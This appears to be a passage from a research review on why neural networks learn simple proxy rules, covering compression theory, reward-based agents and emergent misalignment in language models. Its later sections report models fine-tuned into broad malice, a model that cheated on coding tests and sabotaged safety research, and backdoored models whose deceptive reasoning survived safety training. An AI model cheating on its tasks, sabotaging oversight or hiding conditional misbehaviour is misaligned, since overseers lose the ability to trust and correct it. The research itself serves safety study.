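Nobody has yet compared the weights of CoinRun agents in this way, but Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on image classifiers, using description length instead of the size of the weights. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, they measured the description length of several features separately, then predicted how many training examples a network would need to switch from a simple feature to a more complex one. Earlier experiments had made such a switch look unlikely, because networks kept relying on a simple feature even when a complex one was more accurate.

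### Networks that use only the simplest feature

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained networks to sort points with 50 coordinates into two classes. Any one coordinate was enough to identify a point's class. A single cut separated the classes on the first coordinate, but each of the other 49 required four cuts because the classes alternated in five bands. The researchers built the data, so they could fix the number of cuts, their measure of complexity, before training.

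Shuffling a coordinate's values among the test points tests whether a trained network relied on it. Shuffling the first coordinate, the simple one, reduced the network's accuracy to chance. Shuffling all 49 others made no difference, and neither did shuffling 249 complex coordinates in a larger version. Networks trained on the same number of points without the simple coordinate learned the complex ones and classified every point correctly, so both the data and the networks were adequate for learning them.

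Four standard image networks behaved the same way on pictures that showed a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. All four relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone.

In these experiments the simple feature predicted the class as well as the complex ones did. In another experiment, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues made the simple coordinate uninformative for 10% of the points, so that it predicted the class only 95% of the time. Each complex coordinate, now with seven bands, still predicted it perfectly. Networks of six sizes got about 95% of new points right, and, as before, shuffling the complex coordinates had no effect. The networks scored 98% or more on the training points, so they had memorized most of the exceptions to the simple rule instead of learning a rule that covered them. Networks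 can therefore prefer a simpler rule even when a more complex one is more accurate.

### Gradient starvation

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) explains this by how classifiers learn from their errors. The usual training loss for one example is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. With two classes, this loss pushes the network towards the correct label with strength $1 - p$. The push is 0.5 when the network is undecided ($p = 0.5$), but only 0.01 once a simple feature has raised $p$ to 0.99. The push to learn any other feature from that example is then also 50 times weaker, whether or not the network has learned that feature.

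They illustrate the problem with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can learn to play chess or to follow the arrows. Once it follows the arrows, it makes no mistakes, so it has almost no error left to learn from. They prove, for a simplified model of very wide networks, that if two features interact in training, strengthening the stronger one weakens the network's final response to the other.

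Their remedy is to penalize large outputs instead of large weights. This keeps the network's predictions from ever becoming certain, so it continues to learn even from examples it gets right. They tested this on Colored MNIST, where the network has to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The digit's colour usually matches the label in training but rarely does in the test. An ordinary network got 23.7% of the test images right, and the new penalty raised this to 68.4%. A network given only grey images got 73.0%.

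The network with the penalty had also learned the colour. When it saw colours without digits, it did as badly as the ordinary network, but it was less confident, so the shape could override the colour when both were present. These figures have two limitations. The researchers used test images to choose the strength of the penalty. Also, a quarter of the training labels were deliberately wrong, so the colour predicted the labels better than the shape did. The ordinary network's reliance on colour may therefore not be due to simplicity.

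A network may learn little from a small number of exceptions. In a collection of 162,000 celebrity photographs, blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images. A network trained to recognize blond hair was 94.6% accurate overall but only 40% accurate on blond men. A variant of the penalty raised accuracy on blond men to 83%.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a related result without simplifying to very wide networks. In its data, the label depends on whether two inputs differ, and a third input, the shortcut, matches the label in most examples. The network learns the shortcut first, and its growing reliance on the shortcut suppresses the learning of the other two inputs. If the share of exceptions, where the shortcut doesn't match the label, shrinks fast enough as the number of inputs grows, the network ends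 up wrong on almost every exception, even with enough data to learn the correct rule had there been no shortcut. If the share stays constant, the paper's preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the correct rule but keeps the shortcut in a separate group of neurons.

### A trade-off measured in bits

Marty and colleagues propose a formula for when the exceptions become numerous enough to matter, based on the minimum description length principle, which treats learning as compression. Suppose someone wants to send a list of labels to a person who already has the images. The sender can first send a model that predicts the labels, then any corrections it needs. With an efficient code, a label that the model assigns probability $q$ takes $-\log_2 q$ bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of one half and 5 bits for a probability of 1 in 32.

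The best model is the one that minimizes

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model $p$, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label that result from using $p$ instead of the true probabilities. The first term is a fixed cost and the second grows with the data. A crude model can therefore be best for a small training set, and a more accurate one for a large training set. The complex model overtakes the simple one at

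$$N^* = \frac{L_{\text{complex}} - L_{\text{simple}}}{D_{\text{simple}} - D_{\text{complex}}}$$

The hypothesis is that networks end up with the features an ideal compressor would choose, even though gradient descent does not calculate this sum. If each extra bit of description halves a function's probability under random weights, Bayes' rule puts the change of preference at the same $N^*$, so the formula agrees with the work on the parameter-function map.

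The theory may be compatible with the networks that relied on a 95% accurate coordinate. That coordinate was uninformative for 10% of the points, and each of their labels takes 1 bit to specify, which averages 0.1 bits per point over the whole dataset. Suppose that describing a seven-band rule takes 1,000 bits more than describing a single cut. A network trained on the bands alone might learn them from a few thousand points, but the seven-band rule would give the shorter total description only after 1,000/0.1 = 10,000 points. A training set can therefore be large enough for a network to learn the more accurate rule but too small for it to prefer that rule. Testing this explanation would require repeating the experiment with increasingly large training sets.

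### Measuring a rule's cost by how fast a network learns it

The difficult part is finding $L(p)$, the description length of a trained network. Listing the weights gives figures that are far too high. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) reports that the weights of one MNIST network take more than 8.6 million bits, while sending all 60,000 labels without a model takes 199,000.

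Prequential coding avoids sending the weights. Alice has the labels and Bob has only the images, but both have the same untrained network and training procedure. Alice sends the first few labels without using a model. Both then train the network on them and get the same result, because they follow the same procedure. Alice uses this network's predictions to encode the next batch of labels, both retrain on everything sent so far, and they repeat this until Bob has all the labels. Bob can then train the final network himself. Blier and Ollivier found that sending the MNIST labels this way took about 4,100 bits.

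This total covers both the labels and the model. To isolate the model, Marty and colleagues subtract the number of bits that the labels would have taken with the final network:

$$L(p_N) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[\log_2 p_N(y_i \mid x_i) - \log_2 p_i(y_i \mid x_i)\right]$$

Here $p_i$ is the network trained on the examples before the $i$-th, $p_N$ is the final network, and $y_i$ is the correct label for the image $x_i$. On a graph of the network's error against the number of examples, the formula gives the area between the learning curve and its final level. A rule counts as simple if a network learns it from few examples.

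As an invented example, suppose that a network learning the proxy rule needs 1 extra bit for each of the first 200 labels and none after that, for a total of 200 bits. Suppose also that a network learning the intended rule needs 1 extra bit for each of the first 800 labels and half a bit for each of the next 800, for a total of 800 + 400 = 1,200 bits. The intended rule then takes 1,000 more bits than the proxy.

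Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that, on average, the area is at least as large as the description length of the trained weights, in a code suited to the weights that the same procedure would produce from other labels. The proof assumes that the network fits its training data well but does not memorize it so completely that the weights reveal the labels. In their experiments with 99 networks on CIFAR-100, the area was negative for three networks that had barely learned the task, although a description length cannot be negative. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses the same subtraction and calls it useful but not rigorous.

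Because the area is an upper bound, it could be a larger overestimate for one rule than for another. The switching point is calculated from the difference between two of these estimates, so it could come out too high or too low. The main evidence that the method works for choosing between features is therefore that its predictions match what networks do.

### When the intended rule becomes the cheaper one

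Suppose that the two rules in the example disagree on 2% of the training examples, and that the proxy costs 5 extra bits on each of these. Averaged over all the examples, the proxy costs 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 extra bits. The intended rule makes up for its additional 1,000 bits after

$$N^* = \frac{1{,}000}{0.02 \times 5} = 10{,}000$$

examples, of which 200 distinguish the two rules. This leaves out a small correction. A model that gives the correct label a probability of 1 in 32 in the exceptional cases, without being able to recognize them, must also be slightly unsure about all the others. With two possible labels, that costs it about 0.05 bits on each of the others, and the switch comes after roughly 6,900 examples.

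Leaving out that correction, the number of examples needed is inversely proportional to the share that distinguish the rules:

| Share of examples that distinguish the rules | Examples before the switch |
|---|---|
| 50% | 400 |
| 2% | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 200,000 |
| 0% | never |

If no examples distinguish the two rules, both predict the labels equally well, and the proxy remains 1,000 bits shorter no matter how much data there is. CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level is an example.

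### Tests on coloured digits

To test the theory, Marty and colleagues built their own version of Colored MNIST from a larger collection of handwritten digits. The network had two hidden layers of 256 units and had to decide whether a digit was at least 5. To measure a feature's complexity, they shuffled all the other features so that only this one predicted the label, and trained new networks on larger and larger samples. They then trained networks on the original data, where several features predicted the label, and shuffled one feature at a time in the test images to see which ones the networks relied on.

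In the first scenario, the shape of the digit always gave the correct label, and the colour matched it in 75% of the images. Encoding the labels using the colour alone takes 0.81 bits per label, but networks learn colour much faster than shape. The networks relied mainly on colour when trained on few images and mainly on shape when trained on more. The change happened close to the number of examples the theory predicted.

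The second scenario reverses the roles. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so the shape predicted the label only 85% of the time. Each image belonged to one of two equally common environments, and a digit with a given label was red in one and green in the other, so the colour alone did not help predict the label. A watermark, which was a column of pixels at the edge of each image, revealed the environment. Together, the colour and the watermark gave the label exactly, even where the researchers had flipped it. To use the watermark, a network had to memorize 50 patterns for each environment.

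The shape is the robust feature, because the watermarks and the meaning of the colours can change in a new environment. Networks relied on the shape when trained on moderate amounts of data. With more data from the same source, they switched to the watermark and the colour, again near the predicted point, and so stopped using the rule that would have worked elsewhere.

The formula explains why. Because some labels are flipped, encoding each label takes 0.61 bits when predicting from the shape, and memorizing the patterns eliminates those bits. If learning the patterns takes 5,000 bits more than learning the shape (an invented figure), it becomes worthwhile after about 8,200 examples. When a training set allows both a crude shortcut and an elaborate one, there are therefore two thresholds. Networks use the crude shortcut when the amount of data is below the first, and the elaborate one when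 it is above the second. If the first threshold is higher than the second, no amount of data leads to the robust rule.

Marty and colleagues repeated the tests with different levels of noise, different mixtures of environments and between 1 and 100 watermark patterns per environment. The networks stopped using a feature sooner when it was less reliable, and they switched to the watermark later when there were more patterns. Across these variations, the correlation between the predicted and observed switching points was 0.976. This is the closest agreement between a measured simplicity bias and a network's later choice of feature in any of the experiments so far, and they did not have to adjust the theory to fit the choices it predicted.

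The theory matches the networks less closely near a switch. It predicts that one feature replaces another at a single point, but the networks changed gradually and used both features for a while. This fits LaBonte and Muthukumar's finding that a network can keep a shortcut after learning the correct rule. Longer training is also not a substitute for more examples. In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024), a network trained on images that combined digits with photographs came to rely more on the simpler digits towards the end of training.

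A goal could have the same problem as the shape. In the earlier example of a model that learns to label computer code from an engineer's judgements, the engineer might misjudge 2% of the programs in a predictable way. If reproducing these errors takes 1,000 bits more than giving the true label but saves 5 bits on each misjudged program, then beyond 10,000 judgements the theory favours "give the label this engineer would give". Collecting more judgements from the same engineer would make the problem worse. This extrapolates from coloured digits, but it shows that the theory can favour a different rule even when the intended goal is simpler.

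### The same trade-off in reinforcement learning

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, derive a similar formula for agents that learn from reward. Regret is the difference between the average return of the best possible policy and that of the agent. For an idealized learner, which gives each policy a weight that falls as its regret rises, a complex policy overtakes a simple one after $n^*$ episodes, where

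$$\frac{n^*}{\ln n^*} = \frac{\lambda_{\text{complex}} - \lambda_{\text{simple}}}{G_{\text{simple}} - G_{\text{complex}}}$$

$G$ is a policy's regret, and $\lambda$ is its complexity, measured by how quickly the surrounding region of equally good weights shrinks as the standard for "equally good" becomes stricter. If the two policies have the same regret in training, the simpler one keeps its advantage however much training data is added.

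Agents were trained to find cheese in an empty grid, where the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of levels and anywhere in the rest. They first moved up or left at random. They then headed for the corner, taking the cheese if it was on the way, and only later went straight to the cheese wherever it was. Over 25 training runs, average complexity rose from 28 to 126 to 329 across these three stages, while regret fell. Stopping training at the second stage would have produced an agent with a proxy goal, even though many levels had cheese off the agent's route and could have corrected that goal.

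The theory correctly predicted that complexity would rise each time regret fell. It has not been shown to predict when a switch will happen, and the relation between the idealized learner and gradient descent is still an open problem.

Results from the maze games of Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the simple formula for classifiers does not carry over directly to agents. If only the total number of distinguishing levels mattered, training for twice as long would halve the share of these levels that an agent needs. But in the game where 1% was enough, training for much longer made the agents only slightly more robust. This may be because an agent's actions affect what it experiences. An agent that always runs to the corner seldom reaches cheese anywhere else, so it learns little from levels that could correct it.

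### Choosing the levels where the agent does worst

Developers can show rare levels to the agent more often instead of waiting for them to accumulate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study minimax expected regret, a training objective under which an adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest and the agent learns to keep that regret low. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary picks those levels until the agent's behaviour changes.

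They prove that this works if the training is good enough. When the agent can see which level it is in, some policy is optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training gets within ε of this minimum, the agent's regret is at most ε in every level, and so at most ε on average over any mixture of levels it meets later, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

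The experiments used two approximations to the ideal adversary. One kept a collection of levels with high estimated regret and repeatedly trained the agent on them, and the other also made small random changes to the levels. In the game with the cheese usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded when only 1% of levels were distinguishing, about a tenth of the share ordinary training needed. With exact regret values, the second adversary succeeded in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to 1 level in 100,000.

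Those exact values came from a program that solved each maze, which is impossible for most real tasks. A more practical estimate compares the agent's recent returns with the best return it has ever achieved in the level. This failed in a game about collecting keys to open chests. In levels with few chests, the agent rarely did well by chance, so the estimate of what it could achieve was too low and the adversary overlooked the agent's mistakes. Training with the second adversary then worked worse than ordinary training. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) also finds that existing estimates fail to identify challenging levels, and proposes one that identifies them better.

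An adversary can select a distinguishing level only if it can find or create one. When the original mixture contained no such levels, the second adversary prevented goal misgeneralization only if its random changes could move the cheese out of the corner. The method also needs the reward to be correct in these unusual levels, where a designer is most likely to have overlooked something. A schemer that behaved well in every level it recognized as training would have no regret there, so the adversary would have no basis for picking one level over another.

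### Prediction or measurement

The compression theory requires someone to list the candidate rules in advance. Marty and colleagues knew that their images contained a shape, a colour and a watermark because they had put them there. If they had overlooked the watermark, the theory would have predicted that networks would keep using the shape. The theory also treats the features as separate, although in real tasks a network can often combine many partly informative features. Measuring each description length means training many networks from scratch, which is why the tests used small images and a small network.

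Each measurement of how much data is needed also applies to a particular way of training. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) added a misleading pixel to images of digits and compared two optimizers, ordinary stochastic gradient descent and a newer one called Muon. The network trained with gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, but the one trained with Muon did better when it was bright, because it learned the digit and the pixel at the same time while the other network mainly learned the pixel. Marty and colleagues suggest that a network that has already learned useful structure from other data needs fewer bits to learn a complex rule, so measurements from an untrained network would not apply to it.

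The general theory makes some predictions without any measurement. More data cannot remove a proxy that the data never contradict, a larger share of examples that distinguish the rules makes the network switch sooner, and imperfect labels can eventually lead a network away from the intended rule. But predicting which of two particular rules a network will learn requires measurements for each pair of rules and each method of training. Brown and Young's salience values also have to be measured, although the theory requires measuring only how fast networks learn each feature alone, not which one they choose when both are available.

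When two goals agree throughout training, the theory predicts that the network will learn the simpler one. Measuring their complexity in the same way would require situations in which only one of the goals earns a reward. A developer who can build such situations can usually also add some to the main training, and so change which goal the agent learns. The measurements would then be most useful for estimating how many of these situations to add.

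## Whether the predictions hold in language models

The tests of the compression theory used networks that started from random weights, but language models are first pretrained to predict huge amounts of text about people and characters with all sorts of motives. Developers then fine-tune them to behave in a particular way by training them further on a much smaller set of examples. Marty and colleagues expect pretraining to make complex rules easier to learn.

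Fine-tuning data, like CoinRun's training levels, can fit more than one goal. If every example shows harmful behaviour in one domain, such as medicine, then "behave badly on medical questions" and "behave badly everywhere" fit the data equally well. The two rules differ only on questions from other domains. Language models often learn something close to the broader rule, an effect called emergent misalignment.

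### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect and published it in *Nature* in January 2026. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press summary of the paper, they fine-tuned the language model GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks to make it write code with security flaws. The original model rarely wrote insecure code, but the fine-tuned one did more than 80% of the time. On a set of unrelated questions, the fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. For example, when asked for philosophical thoughts, it suggested that AI should enslave humans.

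The size of the effect depends on which questions are asked. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) notes that the 20% rate comes from eight selected questions, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. A critic of this research adds that a version of GPT-4o trained to comply with harmful requests did almost as badly on those 48 questions.

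The apparent intent behind the code matters more than the code itself. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, one of the researchers, says that training on secure code produced no broad misalignment, and that training on insecure code produced far less of it when the user had requested the code for a computer security class. Weaker models were also less affected by the insecure code, perhaps because they did not understand why giving it to an unsuspecting user is harmful.

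Before publishing, the team gave researchers who did not know the outcome a long list of possible results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising they would find each. *On emergent misalignment*, a collection of early reactions, reports that these researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Evans calls the survey small, but he also knows of no theory that had predicted the effect. Many people still called it obvious after hearing about it.

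Researchers have since found the effect in other kinds of training. Evans describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a Claude model on coding tasks, some of which allowed cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to coding, and it sometimes tried to sabotage safety research. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports a similar result for a reward model, a network that scores a language model's answers to provide the reward for its training. Fine-tuning the reward model on 1,000 harmful preferences from one domain reversed its preferences in seven others. If developers used those scores to train a language model, the reward would be wrong, and it would still be uncertain which goal the model would learn from it.

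### Forcing a model to learn only the narrow rule

In a 2025 talk, *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans suggested that the effect occurs because training rewards malice in one domain and nothing pushes the model to stay aligned elsewhere. This explains why models can learn the broad rule, but not why they learn it instead of the narrow one. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues that compared the two rules directly.

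Those researchers fine-tuned a 48-layer chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. They tried to confine the behaviour to medical questions by adding good advice from other domains, but the model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the examples were harmful. To eliminate general misalignment, they had to dilute the bad advice twelvefold, and the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

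What worked was to penalize any change outside medicine. The training minimized

$$\text{loss on the bad medical advice} + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's predictions on questions from other domains have moved from those of the original chat model. It is zero if the two models give every possible answer the same probability. The setting $\beta$ determines how much such changes cost. With a high enough $\beta$, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. The narrow rule is therefore within the model's reach.

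With a lower $\beta$, the model sometimes gave no misaligned answers at first, but gave them when the researchers scaled up everything it had learned in fine-tuning. It had learned the general rule, but too weakly for the behaviour to show. The comparisons below use models trained with a higher $\beta$, which stayed narrow under this test.

The researchers compared narrow and general solutions of three sizes. The smallest was a single list of numbers added to the model's activations at layer 24, and the other two were adjustments to the weights of that layer. They first measured efficiency, much as Varma and colleagues had in their work on grokking. They multiplied each learned change by different factors and recorded the loss on the medical training data. The narrow solution usually needed a larger change to reach its lowest loss, and its lowest loss was still higher than the general solution's.

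They then measured stability by mixing in random noise. If $x$ is the learned change and $y$ is noise at right angles to it, the perturbed version is

$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x + \varepsilon y$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.6$, for example, 80% of the original change remains. The loss rose more for the narrow solution than for the general one at every noise level and for all three sizes.

The last test was to remove the penalty from a model that had already learned the narrow rule and continue training on the same medical data. The model drifted back to the general solution and became broadly misaligned. This is the most informative test because it rules out the possibility that ordinary training would keep the narrow rule if it found that rule first.

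Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution without using a penalty. They fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice with several schedules for raising and lowering the learning rate. Among runs that fitted the training data equally well, they found none that was meaningfully better aligned on other questions.

Stopping fine-tuning early can work better. In most of the cases in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), it avoided emergent misalignment completely and kept more than 90% of the performance on the narrow task. In those cases, the models must have learned most of the task before the broad misbehaviour appeared. The exception was medical advice, where the two developed together. The comparison of narrow and general solutions used medical data, so its results may not apply equally well to code.

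### Why the general rule fits the medical data better

The unconditional rule may be simpler than the narrow one, and in these experiments it also fitted the medical examples better. The researchers tentatively suggest that this is because a model following the narrow rule must first decide whether a question is medical, and the training loss heavily penalizes even occasional mistakes.

Suppose that a model with the general rule gives the bad answer a probability of 0.9 on every medical question. With the usual loss of $-\ln p$, that costs it 0.105. A model with the narrow rule gives it 0.95 on 97% of the questions, but fails to recognize the other 3% as medical and gives it only 0.01. Its average probability is higher, at 0.92, but its average loss is

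$$0.97 \times 0.051 + 0.03 \times 4.605 = 0.188$$

because a single answer with a probability of 0.01 costs as much as about 90 answers with a probability of 0.95. Training would therefore favour the general rule, although every training example is medical.

The reader objected that language models are very good at recognizing medical questions, and that a model in doubt could simply treat a question as medical. This would make it careless about borderline cases but give it no reason to invite Hitler to dinner. One reply was that even a good classifier should be slightly unsure, since a pain in the jaw might be medical or dental, and that any doubt forces the model to hedge. If this is right, a model with the narrow rule should be less confident in its bad advice when a question seems less medical. Nobody in the discussion had tested this prediction.

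Another objection was that the comparison was unfair, because the narrow models were trained with an extra penalty and so should be expected to fit the medical data less well than models trained only to fit that data. This weakens the evidence from the efficiency test, but it doesn't explain why the models drifted back to the general solution after the penalty was removed.

Neither side explained why bad medical advice and admiration for dictators should fall under one rule. The researchers consider this the bigger question, and it concerns what the model learned before fine-tuning. A model with no general notion of bad behaviour could not gain anything by relying on one.

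### What pretraining makes simple

Evans proposes that fine-tuning selects a personality for the assistant whose replies the model is producing. An assistant that sabotages Python code but is otherwise kind and honest would be a very strange character, and hardly any pretraining text describes one. A generally malicious character is much more familiar, so specifying it takes less new information. Evans does not consider this a full explanation, because networks can also learn very specific behaviours.

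The general rule is short for a model that has already learned to represent a villain, just as *Hamlet* is short to specify for someone who owns a copy. Another experiment by Evans and his colleagues supports this reading. They assembled 90 facts that were harmless individually but together matched Hitler's biography, and a model trained on them took on Hitler's persona. A model that has already read about Hitler can cover all 90 facts with his name instead of learning each one separately. Qureshi (2026), who interviewed Evans, points out that the training data would have passed even a very thorough safety audit.

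Nadaf searched for such a structure in a 14-billion-parameter model before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the same replies through the model twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the replies were identical, any difference in the activations had to come from the description. The differences lay in similar directions across four unrelated domains, including code, with 657 times the overlap expected from random directions.

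Nadaf then blocked these directions throughout a harmful fine-tune, and the rate of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. However, blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that they carry only the general rule. All the measurements come from one model.

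In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that a model adopts one evil persona. Before fine-tuning each model, they used its activations to measure how far each of 822 test prompts was from the average training prompt. Across 12 combinations of models and datasets, the fine-tuned model's answers were more evil for prompts closer to the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness. This correlation is somewhat inflated because they averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the result from the best layer. When they instead told a model to play an evil character, distance did not affect how evil its answers were.

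The format of the data mattered too. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code with the same content, the resulting misalignment was about half as common on average. For several fine-tuned models, they also extracted a "misalignment direction", the average difference between the model's activations on misaligned and aligned answers. The directions for medical and financial advice were very similar (a cosine of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated), but those for medical advice and insecure code were nearly unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned.

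The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Nadaf examined directions that existed before fine-tuning, while Li and colleagues compared directions taken from models after it. A model could have a general representation of recklessness that training on some datasets uses more than training on others. But "behave badly everywhere" only approximates what these models learned, since they misbehave less as inputs become less like the training data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that differences in the length of the training answers mostly explained why its models had at first seemed to recover from misalignment after only a few good examples.

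### Uniform behaviour that is also harmful

Emergent misalignment fits a bias towards uniform behaviour, because fine-tuning usually produced an unconditional change rather than a conditional one. In the theory with a constant kernel, training makes the most slowly varying *change* to the original model that fits the new data. A shift that affects all questions alike varies less than one that applies to medical questions and stops abruptly outside them. The theory therefore predicts the broad shift, even though the narrow one would leave the model's behaviour as it was on almost every question.

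The same theory could explain the pattern Li and colleagues found. A training step changes the outputs most on inputs that are similar to the training example under the kernel, so the effect should fade gradually as similarity falls. The connection is only plausible, because nobody has calculated the kernel for these models and it may not stay constant during fine-tuning.

The result is partly encouraging for Belrose and Pope, who expect networks to avoid abrupt switches in behaviour. The models misbehaved openly enough for a few general questions to reveal it, rather than being helpful in most situations and malicious only in a narrow set of them. But this consistency did not preserve the good behaviour they had before fine-tuning. Like the CoinRun agents that always ran right, they learned a uniform rule that was wrong.

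The results also give some support to the view that training favours simple goals, provided that "simple" means easy to express with what the model already represents. A measure of simplicity that ignores pretraining would have been of little use here, because "give bad medical advice" is a short description of a goal, and its length in English gives no reason to expect a model to find "be malicious" easier. The measurements of efficiency and stability don't depend on the model's answers to general questions, but the researchers made them after the outcome was known, so they are more useful for explaining this result than for predicting others.

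Pretraining is also part of a model's training history, so the result fits Brown and Young's finding that maze agents' existing preferences influence what they learn from later training. Brown and Young could list everything their agents had previously been trained to pursue, but no one can do this for a language model trained on much of the written record.

The same tendency could help developers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the hope that human feedback, though imperfect, is close enough to human values that the simplest way for a pretrained model to fit it is to adopt the intended behaviour. The model might then correct some of its trainers' mistakes instead of copying them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher quoted in *on emergent misalignment*, called the original finding possibly the best AI news of 2025 so far, because it suggests that good behaviours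 in different domains are linked. He did not expect this to last in much more capable systems.

### Conditional behaviour can be learned and kept

Language models do learn conditional rules when the training data require them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied three ways of countering emergent misalignment: mixing in harmless data, training on harmless data afterwards, and presenting the bad behaviour in training as acceptable. Each reduced or eliminated misaligned answers to the usual test questions. But when a prompt resembled the context of the harmful data, the models still misbehaved, often in worse ways than in any training example.

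The compression theory predicts something like this. Harmless examples contradict "behave badly everywhere", so describing the data with that rule takes a longer description, and with enough harmless examples a conditional rule gives the shorter one. But the model can learn a condition that a developer would not choose, such as a feature of the wording or format that happened to accompany the harmful examples. The models described earlier stopped giving misaligned answers once the bad medical advice was sufficiently diluted, but they may still give such answers when the right cue is present, because the general questions may not have contained it.

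These models show that a sharp switch can arise by accident. They are not schemers, since nothing suggests that they behave well in order to pass a test. Belrose and Pope assume that nothing in training pushes a network to treat tests and real use differently. But a dataset provides such a push when bad behaviour happens to coincide with some cue.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), Zhao, Wu and colleagues studied what determines whether a behaviour stays tied to its context. They fine-tuned 120 models, each on one of four behaviours, such as flattering the user or mentioning goblins, and always with the same instruction at the start of the prompt. They measured narrowness as the rate of the behaviour under that instruction minus its average rate under other instructions. If a model mentions goblins in 90% of answers under its training instruction and 30% under the others, its narrowness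 is 60 points.

Before fine-tuning, they also measured how far each instruction moved the model's activations from those of its default persona, the helpful assistant it plays when given no instructions. The farther an instruction moved the activations, the more narrowly the model generalized, with a correlation of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for another. On this account, training in a context close to the default changes something all contexts share, while training in an unusual context changes only the persona specific to that context.

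An intervention by Zhao and colleagues supports the account. They first trained a model to respond to a playful instruction as it would by default, which brought that context much closer to the default persona. They then trained behaviours under the same instruction. The first step reduced the narrowness of flattery from 26.0 points to 5.6, and that of cheating on coding tasks from 18.5 to about zero. The reduction was smaller for goblins, from 61.9 to 51.3.

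How long a conditional behaviour lasts is a separate question from how it arises. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to misbehave under a certain condition. They reported that large models kept this behaviour through safety training, while small models lost it. In the debate over Belrose and Pope's essay, Hubinger called this result by far the strongest evidence on whether training would remove deceptive reasoning on its own.

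A critic in the same debate considered the result very weak evidence about scheming. The researchers had trained the deceptive behaviour directly, whereas a schemer would arrive at it by reasoning from some other goal, and inductive biases may affect the two cases very differently. The critic argued that if models trained to be kind in one context had stayed kind there after being trained to be mean elsewhere, few people would conclude that kindness can't be trained away.

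Hubinger agreed that "disprove" was too strong a word for the result's effect on the opposing hypothesis. But he pointed out that the models' written reasoning was deceptive during the safety training. The training did not remove this deceptive reasoning, and training against adversarial prompts increased it. So the behaviour did not persist only because it went unused during training.

Hubinger's reply is a good answer to the view that training will automatically remove deceptive reasoning because such reasoning is complicated. It has little bearing on Belrose and Pope's claim that networks are unlikely to acquire deceptive reasoning without being trained to, because the models learned this switch from data that rewarded it, as with the switches discussed under spectral bias.

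### Forecasting the outcome before training

Researchers began to test such predictions systematically in the second half of 2026. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) compiled more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would significantly increase a given failure, such as deception or flattery. They tested their forecasters on the five most capable models and on datasets the forecasters had not seen.

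Their best method has one language model read the training data and rate how strongly and how broadly it pushes towards misbehaviour. A simple formula then combines these ratings with how common the failure is in general and how prone the target model already is to it. Given one case where the failure appeared and one where it did not, the method gave the first a higher probability 80.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When half the cases were failures, it classified 69.7% of all cases correctly.

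The forecast relied almost entirely on the rating for breadth. Leading language models asked directly for a forecast did much worse, scoring between 48% and 65%, and models forecasting their own behaviour scored below 50%. The method's probabilities were only moderately informative. About 22% of the test cases were failures, and the method's average squared error was 0.134, compared with about 0.17 for giving every case a probability of 22%.

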